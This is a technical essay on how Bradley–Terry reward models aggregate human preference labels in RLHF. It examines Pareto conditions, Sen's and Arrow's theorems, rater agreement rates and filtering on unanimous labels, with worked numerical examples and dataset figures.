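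These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because the "majority" for each pair is whichever single rater saw it. With one label per pair, every win is by one to nothing. With more labels, the margins can differ and the guarantee can disappear. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which A beats B by three labels to two, A beats C by three to two, and B beats C by ten to one. The majorities are consistent with the ranking A-B-C, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B about 0.32 above A because B beats C by such a wide margin.

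Noothigattu and colleagues show that the loss has a finite minimum only if, among responses linked by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from each one to every other. No chain leads to a response that never lost. Both cases in Theorem 3.3 include such a response, so its reward would grow without limit. A small penalty on the squares of the rewards prevents this, and the win-count argument still holds because the penalty only adds another term that increases with r_i.

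### When the only label on a pair loses

Xiao and colleagues also prove, in Proposition 3.2, that the fitted rewards don't satisfy Pareto optimality, which they define by the observed-labels reading. Their example is the three-response cycle. Each response has one win, so all three get equal rewards, and no chosen response scores above the one it beat.

The loss is lowest when all three responses tie. With equal rewards, each label adds log 2 to the loss, for a total of about 2.08. If the reward model instead gave A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first two labels would add 0.31 each, but the label for C over A would add 2.13, and the total would rise to 2.75. The ranking breaks only one Pareto requirement while the tie breaks three, but the tie has a lower loss because the loss depends on the size of each mistake as well as the number of mistakes.

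With four responses, the reward model can even reverse a label that no rater contradicted. Suppose the six labels are A over B, B over C, B over D, C over A, D over A and C over D.

| Response | Beat | Lost to | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C, D | 1 |
| B | C, D | A | 2 |
| C | A, D | B | 2 |
| D | A | B, C | 1 |

B has two wins and A has one, so B gets the higher reward, even though the only rater who compared them picked A. The gap is log 3, about 1.1, so the model predicts that B beats A three times in four.

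This is a reasonable inference if we treat labels as evidence. B beat both C and D, and both of them beat A. The ranking B-C-D-A contradicts only the label on A and B, while every other ranking contradicts at least two labels. Someone who wanted to overrule as few raters as possible would therefore also put B above A. But under the observed-labels reading, putting B above A violates the Pareto principle, because every label on that pair favors A.

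Xiao and colleagues call the failure "not critical", partly because no method can satisfy the axiom when a labeler's preferences are cyclic. Their Theorem 3.3 strengthens this argument. If every pair has one label and there is no cycle, the labels form a ranking, and by the theorem the fitted rewards reproduce it. So a reward model with a free reward for each response breaks an observed-labels requirement only when no reward function could meet them all. In that case it may break more of them than it has to, as the three-way tie does.

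Their other reason is less convincing in this setting. They propose taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the rewards, and prove that this restores Pareto optimality when several labelers each give a complete ranking. With one label per pair, the majority vote is just that label, so the modified loss is identical to the ordinary one, as they acknowledge, and the cycles remain.

### A Pareto condition based on counts

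Noothigattu and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Pareto efficiency. Their result and that of Xiao and colleagues are both correct, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two papers use the name for different conditions. Noothigattu and colleagues use the count-based condition from earlier, which applies when A beats B more often than it loses to B and also has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response. It then requires A's reward to be at least as high as B's, so a tie is enough.

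Suppose the condition applies but the fitted rewards put A below B. Swapping those two rewards and leaving the rest unchanged would fit the labels between A and B better. It would also better fit the labels comparing A and B with the other responses, because A has the stronger record against each of them. The total loss would fall, so the original rewards couldn't have minimized it.

When each pair has one label and a prompt has three or more responses, the condition covers at most one pair per prompt. Every count is 0 or 1, so A has more wins than B against X only if A beat X and B lost to X. This must hold for every other response, so A must have won all its comparisons and B must have lost all of its own. In a strict ranking of nine responses, the condition covers only the first and last responses, while the observed-labels reading covers all 36 pairs. In the four-response example, no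 response won every comparison, so the condition covers no pairs and the reversed label on A and B doesn't violate it.

Noothigattu and colleagues reject the observed-labels reading using a cycle in which A beats B 100 times, B beats C once and C beats A once. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A about 4.7 above B, with C exactly halfway between them, rather than tying all three. This ranking agrees with the 100 labels and contradicts both of the single ones. Their own condition doesn't apply to A and B here either, because B has a win against C and A doesn't, but the fit still ranks the pair correctly.

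### Sen's theorem and the raters' private pairs

All the conflicts so far have involved a cycle, but even consistent labels can force the reward model to rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it. This follows from a theorem about personal freedom in Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen says society should let you decide personal matters, such as the color of your walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people would like you to choose differently.

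Sen stated this idea of freedom in a deliberately weak form, called minimal liberalism, which requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes on which their own preference is decisive. He proved that no method of social choice can guarantee this and also satisfy the Pareto principle for every possible combination of preferences.

The standard illustration involves a prude, a lewd neighbor, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the neighbor enjoy it. The neighbor would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Each person decides about his own reading, so the prude's preference ranks nobody reading the book above the prude reading it, and the neighbor's preference ranks the neighbor reading it above nobody reading it. But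 both would rather have the prude read it than the neighbor. As Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* explains, these three judgments form a cycle.

Raters who each label a different pair can be in the same position. Suppose a chatbot writes three responses to a request to check a household budget. X is warm and correct, Y is the same as X except for an arithmetic error, and Z is correct but curt. Rater 1 likes curt answers and ranks the responses Z-X-Y, from best to worst. Rater 2 dislikes curtness more than the error and ranks them X-Y-Z. The developers show rater 1 only X and Z, and rater 2 only Y and Z.

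| | Full ranking | Pair shown | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Z-X-Y | X and Z | Z over X |
| Rater 2 | X-Y-Z | Y and Z | Y over Z |

The labels put Y above Z and Z above X, so the only ordering that agrees with both is Y-Z-X. A reward model that fully satisfies the observed-labels reading must therefore prefer Y, which contains the arithmetic error, to X, the same answer without it. Both raters would reject this, but neither was asked to compare X and Y. If the two raters are the whole population, the population reading requires X above Y, so no ordering can satisfy both readings.

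If both raters' rankings are random and independent, the chance of such a conflict is 1 in 18. The conflict in the table requires one specific ranking from each rater, which has probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The same conflict with X and Y exchanged, where both raters prefer Y but the labels force X above it, is equally likely, so the total is 2/36. The chance that the labels force the order both raters prefer is 4 in 18, and the chance that they force an order on X and Y when the raters disagree is also 4 in 18. In the remaining half of cases, the labels don't force an order.

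A conflict needs a response like Z, which one rater likes best and the other likes least. Real preferences aren't random, and such responses should be less common when raters mostly agree. But developers who never collect a label on X and Y can't notice the conflict.

### Replies to Sen

*The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023), a historical review, covers two rounds of the long debate over Sen's theorem. The first appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1971, with contributions from Hillinger and Lapham and from Ng, and the second in *Analyse & Kritik* in 1996, with contributions from Buchanan and Mueller. Sen replied in both. The main replies to the theorem apply fairly directly to raters, though some work less well there than others.

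One reply is to limit which combinations of preferences the method has to handle. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, a paper comparing Sen's idea of freedom with Philip Pettit's, treats this as a standard solution. In the book example, the conflict arises only because people have preferences about what the other person reads. Raters can't avoid such preferences, since their job is to judge responses that other people will receive. The usual restriction for preventing majority cycles doesn't help either. It requires that the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. The two raters above meet this requirement if we put the responses in the order Z, X, Y, and they still produce the conflict.

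Another reply is that people can bargain. The prude and the neighbor would both be better off if the prude agreed to read the book and the neighbor agreed not to. Allan Gibbard developed a related idea in 1974, that people may waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. Raters can't make such a deal because they don't know which pairs other raters have seen, but the developers could do something similar on their behalf by collecting more labels. If one rater also compares X and Y and picks X, the labels form a cycle and all three rewards come out equal. If both raters compare X and Y, the fit puts X about 0.84 above Y, with Z halfway between them. The rewards then match the shared preference but contradict both of the original labels.

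Ng replies by appealing to the strength of preferences, which ordinary labels don't record. This omission is partly why the conflict can arise. The average-utility reward described earlier would put X above Y, but developers would need more than the two labels in the table to estimate it.

Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that when you exercise a right, such as the right to choose the color of your walls, you settle one fact about the world, and society then ranks the possibilities that remain. This is a serious objection to Sen's description of a right as a power to decide how society ranks two outcomes, and an even stronger one to the idea that a rater has a right over a pair. A rater who labels X and Z is giving an opinion the developers asked for, not choosing anything for themselves. The reward model can rank the pair the other way without violating anyone's freedom.

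Sen was more willing to limit the Pareto principle than to give up liberty. This is attractive in the book example, because the preference that both people share is partly a wish to interfere in each other's reading, and we may not want to give such wishes much weight. But in the budget example the shared preference is for correct arithmetic, and there is no good reason to discount it. The raters' power over their pairs, however, looks arbitrary. If the developers had shown rater 1 the pair Y and Z, and rater 2 the pair X and Z, the labels would have been Z over Y and X over Z. The only ordering that agrees with both would then be X-Z-Y, which respects the shared preference. So when the two principles conflict in preference data, we should relax the observed-labels requirement.

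### Mishra's application to human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Sen's theorem and Kenneth Arrow's older impossibility theorem to RLHF. Arrow proved that if a method for turning everyone's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking satisfies the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must have a dictator. Independence means that the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds when the method only has to pick a winner.

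When one labeler ranks all the responses to a prompt and the reward model reproduces that ranking, the model satisfies the Pareto principle and independence on that prompt, because the labeler is a dictator there. When different raters label different pairs, the fitted model can violate independence. In the four-response example, the label on A and B favored A, but the comparisons with C and D led the model to rank B above A. If A had instead beaten both C and D and B had lost to both, the model would have ranked A above B.

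Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that developers who use different voting rules may end up with differently aligned models even if their raters have the same preferences. He therefore recommends that developers disclose their rules, for instance in the model's documentation. This advice is sensible whether or not the theorem applies exactly, because fitting a reward model involves choosing how to combine preferences. The win-count result shows that this choice may not be obvious from the formula for the loss.

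Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that a democratic form of RLHF can't respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater, but the example meant to show this doesn't work. Two raters consider three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't fascist (2), and that its agenda is too complicated to say (3). The first rater ranks them 3-1-2 and the second ranks them 2-3-1. Respecting individual rights puts 3 over 1 and 2 over 3, which Mishra says breaks the Pareto principle. But the raters agree only that 3 is better than 1, and the resulting order, 2-3-1, respects that. It is also the second rater's own ranking, which is always admissible.

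For Sen's conflict to arise, the second rater would have to rank the statements 1-2-3. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, while their separate decisions would put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1. That ranking doesn't fit the story, in which the second rater wants the model to say that the party isn't fascist. The mistake doesn't affect Sen's theorem, but it shows that conflicts of this kind need a fairly special combination of preferences and strong political disagreement isn't enough to produce them.

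Mishra's broader claim, that any AI system trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension", goes further than the theorem. Sen proved only that no method can satisfy both principles for every possible combination of preferences. A particular group of raters may have preferences that allow both, as 17 out of 18 random pairs of raters do in the example with X, Y and Z. The theorem also applies only if raters have private domains, and a single label on a randomly assigned pair doesn't create one.

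Users may have a better claim to a private domain than raters do. Mishra mentions a student who doesn't want a classroom chatbot to answer them in language they consider racist. Plausibly, this student's preference should decide how the chatbot talks to them, whatever other people think. Mishra recommends training separate models for particular groups of users, and a reward model that takes the user into account could serve the same purpose. Either approach would avoid the conflict if users cared only about the answers they receive. If they also care what the chatbot tells other people, as they may well do about politics, Sen's problem can come back.

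## Two raters per pair: agreement and split pairs

Under the observed-labels reading, the Pareto principle requires the reward model to follow the rater when only one person labels a pair. When two people label it, the reward model must follow them only if they pick the same response. If they disagree, the pair is split, and the reward model may rank the two responses either way.

Suppose a share p of the population prefers A to B, and developers draw two raters at random. Both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability

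p² + (1 − p)².

Sometimes both raters pick the response that most people like less. If p is above one half, this happens in a fraction (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²) of the pairs on which the raters agree.

| Share preferring A | Raters agree | Raters split | Agreeing pairs that go against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 48% | 31% |
| 70% | 58% | 42% | 16% |
| 80% | 68% | 32% | 6% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% | 1% |

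In the earlier example of 1,000 separate pairs, each with a 70% majority, one label per pair creates 1,000 requirements and permits a single combination of orderings. After a second label on each pair, about 420 pairs are split and only about 580 requirements remain, so the principle permits about 2^420 combinations. More labels make the principle less demanding because a single disagreement removes the requirement for that pair, and no later label can restore it.

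The remaining requirements are more reliable. About 90 of the 580 go against the majority, compared with 300 of the original 1,000. A reward model that follows the agreed labels will match a new rater on those pairs 64% of the time, up from 58% with single labels.

The all-raters reading gives the same 580 requirements only if the same two people label every pair.

### How often raters agree in practice

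Few public datasets have exactly two human labels on every pair. CheemsBench (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025, *CHEEMS*), a Chinese-language benchmark for reward models, comes close. It has 2,492 prompts with five responses each. For every prompt, different annotators independently do five tasks, each comparing three adjacent responses. Five such tasks are possible only if the responses form a circle, so this design gives each of the five pairs of direct neighbors two judgments and each of the other five pairs one. As a quality check, two annotators also work on each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement.

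Wen and colleagues turn disagreements into ties. Their algorithm finds cycles in the judgments and merges all the responses in a cycle into one rank. In the simplest cycle, one annotator puts A above B and another puts B above A. Merging can also override an agreement. If both annotators put A above B, but other judgments put B above C and C above A, all three responses end up tied. Without the ties, the benchmark has 17,600 of a possible 24,920 comparisons, or 71%. The missing 29% isn't a disagreement rate, because annotators could also report ties themselves.

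Agreement rates are easier to find than double-labeled datasets. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's labelers agreed 72% of the time about which of two summaries was better, and OpenAI later measured 72.6% agreement for InstructGPT. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students compared 300 pairs of responses in Chinese, with ties allowed. They agreed nearly 80% of the time, but all three had research interests in computer science, so they may be more alike than raters from the general population.

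Other datasets have more than two labels per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found opposing preferences on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. It didn't count pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Two raters drawn from such a group would split less often than the whole group, since one dissenter is enough to divide the group.

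Published data can make agreement look higher than it was. Zhang and colleagues note that the public version of HelpSteer2 excludes pairs with high disagreement. That version has about 10,000 pairs, while they worked with about 12,000.

### What an agreement rate says about consensus

We can't tell from an agreement rate of 72% how many pairs the population is unanimous on. The population might divide 83 to 17 on every pair and be unanimous on none. Or it might be unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, since 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72.

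The second case is the most favorable one possible. Two random raters agree at least half the time on any pair, so if the population is unanimous on a share u of pairs, the agreement rate a is at least u + (1 − u)/2. Rearranging gives

u ≤ 2a − 1.

If two raters agree on 72% of pairs, the population can be unanimous on at most 44% of pairs, so the population reading requires nothing on at least 56%. This assumes that each person would always give the same answer about a pair. If people sometimes answer at random, two raters can disagree even on a pair where everyone has the same underlying preference, and the 44% limit no longer holds.

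The agreement rate also determines how often a third rater would agree with two who agree with each other. Three raters can be paired in three ways. All three pairs agree if the raters are unanimous, and exactly one agrees if they split two to one. If t is the fraction of comparisons on which all three raters agree, the average agreement rate between two raters is a = (3t + (1 − t))/3, so t = (3a − 1)/2. At 72% agreement, t is 58%, so when two raters agree, a third agrees with them 0.58/0.72, or about 81%, of the time. This holds however opinions vary from one pair of responses to another, as long as the developers draw the raters at random and nobody reports a tie.

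### What two matching labels say about everyone

Two matching labels say much less about a particular pair. One way to measure this is to ask how large the dissenting share of the population could be before n matching labels became implausible. If a share s would pick the other response, n random raters all miss the dissenters with probability (1 − s)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the dissenting share:

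s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Matching labels | Upper bound on the dissenting share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3% |

Even when both raters prefer the same response, a large majority of people could prefer the other one. The upper bound on the share who do falls below one half only after five matching labels. Even after a hundred, millions of people in a large country could still prefer the other response.

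Two labels for A can be decent evidence that most people prefer A, but they are nearly useless for telling whether everyone does, which is the condition for the Pareto principle to apply under the population reading. A Bayesian calculation shows the difference. Let p be the share of people who prefer A, and suppose every value of p is equally likely before we see any labels. After two labels for A, the probability density of p is 3p². The chance that a third rater picks A is the mean of this density, 3/4. The chance that most people prefer A is 87.5%, but the chance that at least 90% do is only 27%, and the chance that at least 99% do is 3%.

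The uniform prior implies that two raters agree two-thirds of the time, which is slightly less often than OpenAI's labelers did (72%). This is why the estimate of 81% above is higher than 3/4.

### Shared guidelines and discussion

These calculations assume that the two raters are independent draws from the population. Developers often try to make raters agree, which weakens the assumption. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on summaries about 73% of the time, but about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed together. Agreement would rise from 73% to 95% if the second person copied the first about four times in five and otherwise judged independently.

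If the second rater always copies the first, two matching labels give no more information than one, and the upper bound on the dissenting share rises from 78% back to 95%. Written guidelines can have the same effect even if the raters never communicate. If the instructions say to prefer the shorter of two correct answers, two careful raters will agree on many pairs where the public wouldn't.

When two annotators disagree, Wen and colleagues have them discuss the case and settle it according to the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". Harder cases go to other teams and finally to the algorithm's developers. This is a sensible way to build a consistent benchmark, but the resulting agreement is about how to apply the guidelines. A claim that everyone prefers the chosen response would need separate evidence.

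Narrow questions produce even more agreement. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use a remembered preference, had two annotators check whether its test materials were valid. They agreed on over 99% of judgments. On one question, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Agreement this high is unlikely when people choose between two reasonable answers to an open question.

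Using a language model as the second rater doesn't solve the problem either. In *TaP*, models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. Models trained on similar data may share preferences that many people don't have.

### Whether a split is noise or a difference in taste

Two raters can split because they want different things or because one of them chose carelessly. Zhang and colleagues examined disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste. A pair could have several causes. Length was a factor in 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, errors in the responses in 14% and 24%, and ambiguity in the prompt in about a fifth of each. The researchers inferred these causes by reading the responses and agreed only moderately on which ones applied, so the exact percentages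 are uncertain.

For the Pareto principle, it matters whether raters split because people differ or because each person is inconsistent. On one pair, 70% of people might always pick A and 30% always pick B. On another, everyone might lean toward A but pick it only 70% of the time. Two different raters would agree 58% of the time in both cases. On the first pair, the population reading requires nothing. On the second, everyone prefers A on balance, so there is a good case for requiring A above B, even though two raters will often split.

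Asking the same person twice can distinguish the two cases. In the first, a rater always repeats their answer, and in the second, they repeat it only 58% of the time. More generally, the probability that a person gives the same answer twice, minus the probability that two people agree, is twice the variance across the population in each person's probability of picking A. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) similarly use a dataset that links pairs of labels by the same person to estimate how much preferences vary. They prove that standard estimation methods can't do this without information about who gave which label.

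A question should be repeated late enough that raters don't just remember their first answer. In the three-day experiment, participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences but only 59% of their slight ones, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the strong preferences to test models. Keeping only strong preferences is a cheaper way to remove unreliable labels than hiring a second rater, but it can't detect when two people have strong and opposite preferences.

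### What training does with a split pair

A split pair adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss, one for each label. If d is A's reward minus B's, the total is

log(1 + e^(−d)) + log(1 + e^d),

which is smallest at d = 0. Taken alone, then, a split pair pulls the two rewards together. The Pareto principle would allow any gap in either direction, but the loss treats disagreement as evidence that the responses are about equally good.

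The pull can also keep an agreed pair's gap finite when the pairs share parameters. Suppose the reward is w times a response's politeness, as before, and the responses in each of 100 pairs differ by one unit. If 70% of people prefer the politer response, two raters per pair will typically give 49 pairs where both pick the politer response, 9 where both pick the blunter one, and 42 splits. That is 140 labels for the politer response and 60 for the blunter one. The loss is smallest at w = log(140/60), about 0.85, where the model correctly predicts that 70% of raters will pick the politer response but breaks the requirements on the nine pairs where both raters preferred the blunter one.

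In practice, reward models don't reliably give split pairs a small gap. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the combined helpfulness scores that HelpSteer2's annotators gave each response. On new pairs, the average gap between the predicted scores was 1.57 when the annotators agreed on a preference and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When they had strong and opposite preferences, it was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreed preferences than to the gap for ties. The model seems to have learned which response people usually prefer, but not when they will disagree.

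Halpern and colleagues note that prominent projects replace each pair's labels with the majority vote before training. When two raters disagree there is no majority, so the developers need a rule for breaking ties. If they toss a coin, the final label favors A with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, which is also the probability that one random rater favors A. The second rater therefore doesn't make the label any more reliable.

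Three raters are the smallest group for which a vote helps. If 70% of raters prefer one response, at least two out of three will pick it 78% of the time. For OpenAI's summaries, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* instead trains on the fraction of annotators who chose each response. With two raters, this fraction can only be 0, one half or 1, so it is a crude estimate for any single pair. If 70% of all annotators would choose a response, the typical error is about 32 percentage points. These errors average out over many pairs, but they wouldn't if the developers discarded the split pairs.

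### Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree

Developers may still prefer to delete split pairs. Deleting them doesn't change what the observed-labels reading requires. The remaining labels are more accurate, but there are fewer of them.

*CompOrca* (2026) measured this trade-off on a different kind of label. A language model judged five times whether each response complied with its instructions. Human annotators checked 450 of the responses, chosen to include many disputed cases.

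| Model runs that had to agree | Responses kept | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 388 | 87.6% |
| 3 | 345 | 89.6% |
| 4 | 318 | 91.5% |
| 5 | 300 | 92.0% |

The second run removed 62 responses. We calculate from the percentages that the first run had labeled about 27 of these wrongly and 35 correctly, so the filter removed over a third of the errors but discarded more correct labels than wrong ones. These were repeated runs of one model, which can share the same mistakes. Using two people instead might produce a larger improvement but lose more data.

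When only one of five runs labeled a response noncompliant, the human annotators agreed with that label 55% of the time. Deleting these responses is therefore safer than trusting the majority vote.

With preferences, the deleted pairs also contain information about how far apart two responses are. In the politeness example, keeping only agreed pairs leaves 49 for politeness and 9 against, so the best w is log(49/9), about 1.7, which is twice the correct value. The model then predicts that 84% of raters will pick the politer response. It still ranks the responses correctly, but doubling every reward has the same effect on the language model as doubling β, the setting for how strongly training favors higher rewards.

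Developers who know about the doubling can correct for it by halving the rewards, but they still lose some precision. If 1,000 such pairs each have two labels, the standard error of the estimate of w is about 0.05 using all 2,000 labels and about 0.06 using only the agreed pairs. The loss is modest even though the filter removes 42% of the pairs, because an agreed pair gives more information about w than a split one.

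The calculation is less reassuring when preferences differ by topic. Raters' disagreements are often about length, format or when to refuse a request. A reward model trained only on agreed pairs has few examples of these disputes to learn from, but it must still score such responses when developers use it for training.

### Unanimous labels and the average reward

Shirali and colleagues give a more surprising argument for using only unanimous labels. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function, and want to train a language model on the average reward across types. This target satisfies the population reading, as does the average utility discussed earlier. They assume that people of each type choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that one person of every type labels every pair.

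Under this formula, if a type's reward for A exceeds its reward for B by a gap g, the odds that someone of that type picks A are e^g. When the types choose independently, the odds that they all pick A rather than all pick B are the product of these individual odds, or e raised to the sum of the gaps. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of types gives the average gap. Given enough data, the method can therefore recover the average reward from the unanimous labels alone.

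Suppose there are three equally common types. One prefers A by 4 points and the other two each prefer B by 1.5 points, so A's average reward is a third of a point higher than B's.

| Labels used | Share favoring A |
|---|---|
| One random rater | 45% |
| Two random raters, when they agree | 40% |
| One rater of each type, when all three agree | 73% |

The 73% share corresponds to odds of e, whose logarithm is 1, and dividing by three gives the correct average gap. The other two rows would lead a reward model to rank B higher. Filtering for agreement between two random raters makes this worse, because it amplifies the majority's preference without recording how strong any preference is. So Shirali and colleagues' result doesn't justify the common practice of hiring two raters and keeping only the pairs they agree on.

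It doesn't support requiring the reward model to agree with every unanimous label either. In the example, 27% of the unanimous labels favor B, and the correct reward contradicts all of them.

The method also discards more than 95% of the labels in the example, because all three types agree only 4.5% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and reaches the right answer with unlimited data must ignore every pair with a disagreement. The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and original models give them. Developers can use all the labels by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results, but this takes more training and requires knowing each rater's type.

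Shirali and colleagues relabeled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data using three types of simulated rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on one random type's label per pair agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. But they generated new labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so they never discarded a pair. Developers using real raters would have to pay for every additional round, and a pair like the one in the example would need about 22 rounds on average.

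## Five raters ranking four statements: the Habermas Machine data

When five people all rank the same four responses, everyone has compared every pair, so no labels are missing. Google DeepMind collected data of this kind for the Habermas Machine, a system of language models that helps small groups find common ground on political questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. In a typical session, about five people spent an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private, and the machine wrote several statements meant to win the whole group's support. The participants ranked these statements, criticized the winner, and then ranked a second set that took their criticisms into account.

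The machine had already filtered the statements that participants ranked. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the machine samples 16 drafts for each statement, predicts how every group member would rank them, and keeps only the winner of this simulated vote. The participants therefore ranked four winners, which probably made agreement harder than it would have been with unfiltered drafts.

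PrefLib, a public library of voting data, lists 2,710 elections from these experiments, each with five participants and four statements. Some groups produced more than one of these elections. A session could produce two on each of three questions, so all 2,710 could have come from as few as about 450 sessions.

Within an election, the all-raters and observed-labels readings therefore require the same things. The population reading does too if the statement is only for those five people, as it was in the experiments, but not if developers use the rankings to train a reward model for everyone else.

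### How often all five people agree

Nasipuri and colleagues fitted reward models to these elections and reported how often the models broke the raters' preferences. They don't report how many pairs were unanimous, but their violation rates imply it. They count violations on unanimous pairs separately from violations on pairs where a majority prevailed over at least one dissenter, which we can call contested pairs. With a standard Bradley–Terry fit, the rates were 2.24% for unanimous pairs, 22.71% for contested pairs and 17.51% overall. If u is the share of pairs that are unanimous, then

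2.24u + 22.71(1 − u) = 17.51,

so u = 5.20/20.47, or about 25%. This share depends on the raters and not on the reward model, so other fits to the same data should give a similar answer. They do: the paper's other results, for three methods and several numbers of features, all imply between 24% and 26%. The calculation leaves out a few pairs that the researchers dropped to remove cycles, so the share of all pairs is slightly lower.

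If the five rankings were random and independent, all five people would agree on a pair of statements with probability 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%. Real groups agreed about four times as often, so on average about one and a half of the six pairs in an election were unanimous.

The 25% figure also limits how often two members of a group agreed with each other. Five people form ten pairs of people. If they split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, and if they split three to two, four do. The overall agreement rate between two people therefore lies between 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 55% and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%. This is a little below the 72.6% that OpenAI measured for InstructGPT, whose labelers followed instructions and judged less controversial material.

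As with two raters, the figure doesn't show that the public is unanimous on any pair. If 76% of people preferred one of the two statements in every pair, five randomly chosen people would all agree on about 25% of pairs.

Tessler and colleagues also report how often groups were unanimous on the political question itself, which is easy to confuse with unanimity about the statements. In one set of experiments, all the members of a group were on the same side of the question 22.8% of the time before the discussion and 38.6% afterwards. These rates don't measure agreement about the statements, since people on the same side can rank them differently and people who disagree on the question can still agree that a statement is badly written.

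Some unanimous preferences may have little to do with politics. When Tessler and colleagues compared the machine's statements with ones by human mediators, they found that length affected how participants ranked them. The available evidence doesn't suggest that vague statements win broader support. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measured ambiguity by how much simulated raters disagreed about what a text implies in particular cases. They found that more ambiguous statements didn't attract broader support in two large public discussions.

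### What unanimity leaves open

Four statements have 24 possible orderings. If all five raters prefer one statement to another, that rules out half of them. The number ruled out by further unanimous pairs depends on whether the pairs share a statement.

| Unanimous pairs | Example | Admissible orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 24 |
| 1 | A above B | 12 |
| 2 | A above B and C | 8 |
| 2 | A above B; C above D | 6 |
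| 3 | A above B, C and D | 6 |
| 3 | A above C; B above C and D | 5 |
| 3 | A above B; B above C; so A above C | 4 |
| 4 | A and B above C and D | 4 |
| 4 | A above B, C and D; B above C | 3 |
| 5 | A above B, C and D; B above C and D | 2 |
| 6 | All five people submit the same ranking | 1 |

If elections are close to the average, the five raters typically agree unanimously on one or two pairs, and the Pareto principle then allows between 6 and 12 of the 24 possible orderings. Majority rule is much more demanding. Five people can't tie on a pair if they rank the statements strictly, so every pair has a majority. Unless those majorities form a cycle, only one ordering fits them all.

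Suppose five people submit these rankings:

| Rater | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A-B-C-D |
| 2 | A-B-D-C |
| 3 | A-B-C-D |
| 4 | B-C-A-D |
| 5 | B-D-C-A |

All five raters rank B above both C and D. The group prefers A to B, A to C, and C to D by three to two each, and A to D by four to one.

The Pareto principle requires only that B rank above C and D. A can take any of the four positions, and C and D can go in either order, so eight orderings satisfy the principle. The winner must be A or B, but the principle doesn't determine which.

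The majority preferences fit only the ordering A-B-C-D. A beats every other statement by a majority, so it also wins under Schulze's method, the voting rule that the Habermas Machine uses. But a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each statement ranks B first. Since every pair has five labels, the fitted rewards rank the statements by total wins. B has 12 wins to A's 10 because the three raters who prefer A put B second, while the other two put A third or last. B's fitted reward is about 0.54 higher than A's, so the model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, although only two of the five raters prefer B.

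Both A-B-C-D and B-A-C-D satisfy the Pareto principle. When every rater ranks every response, a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each response can't reverse a unanimous preference, because the response everyone prefers always has more wins than the other. It can still reverse a majority preference, as it does here with A and B.

### A linear reward with small corrections

A separate reward for each statement cannot score new ones, so Nasipuri and colleagues use a linear reward, which computes the score from features of the text. A pretrained language model turns each question and statement into 768 numbers, and the reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by its own learned weight. The same weights apply to every election.

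Linear rewards can't produce every ranking, and Ge and colleagues' impossibility result shows that fitting one with the usual loss can violate even unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues deal with this by giving each response a small correction:

reward = weights · features + correction.

Suppose A, B and C have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the raters want the order B-C-A. A linear reward can order them only as C-B-A or A-B-C, unless it ties all three. If the weight is 1 and we add a correction of 1.001 to B's reward, the rewards become 0, 2.001 and 2, which gives the right order.

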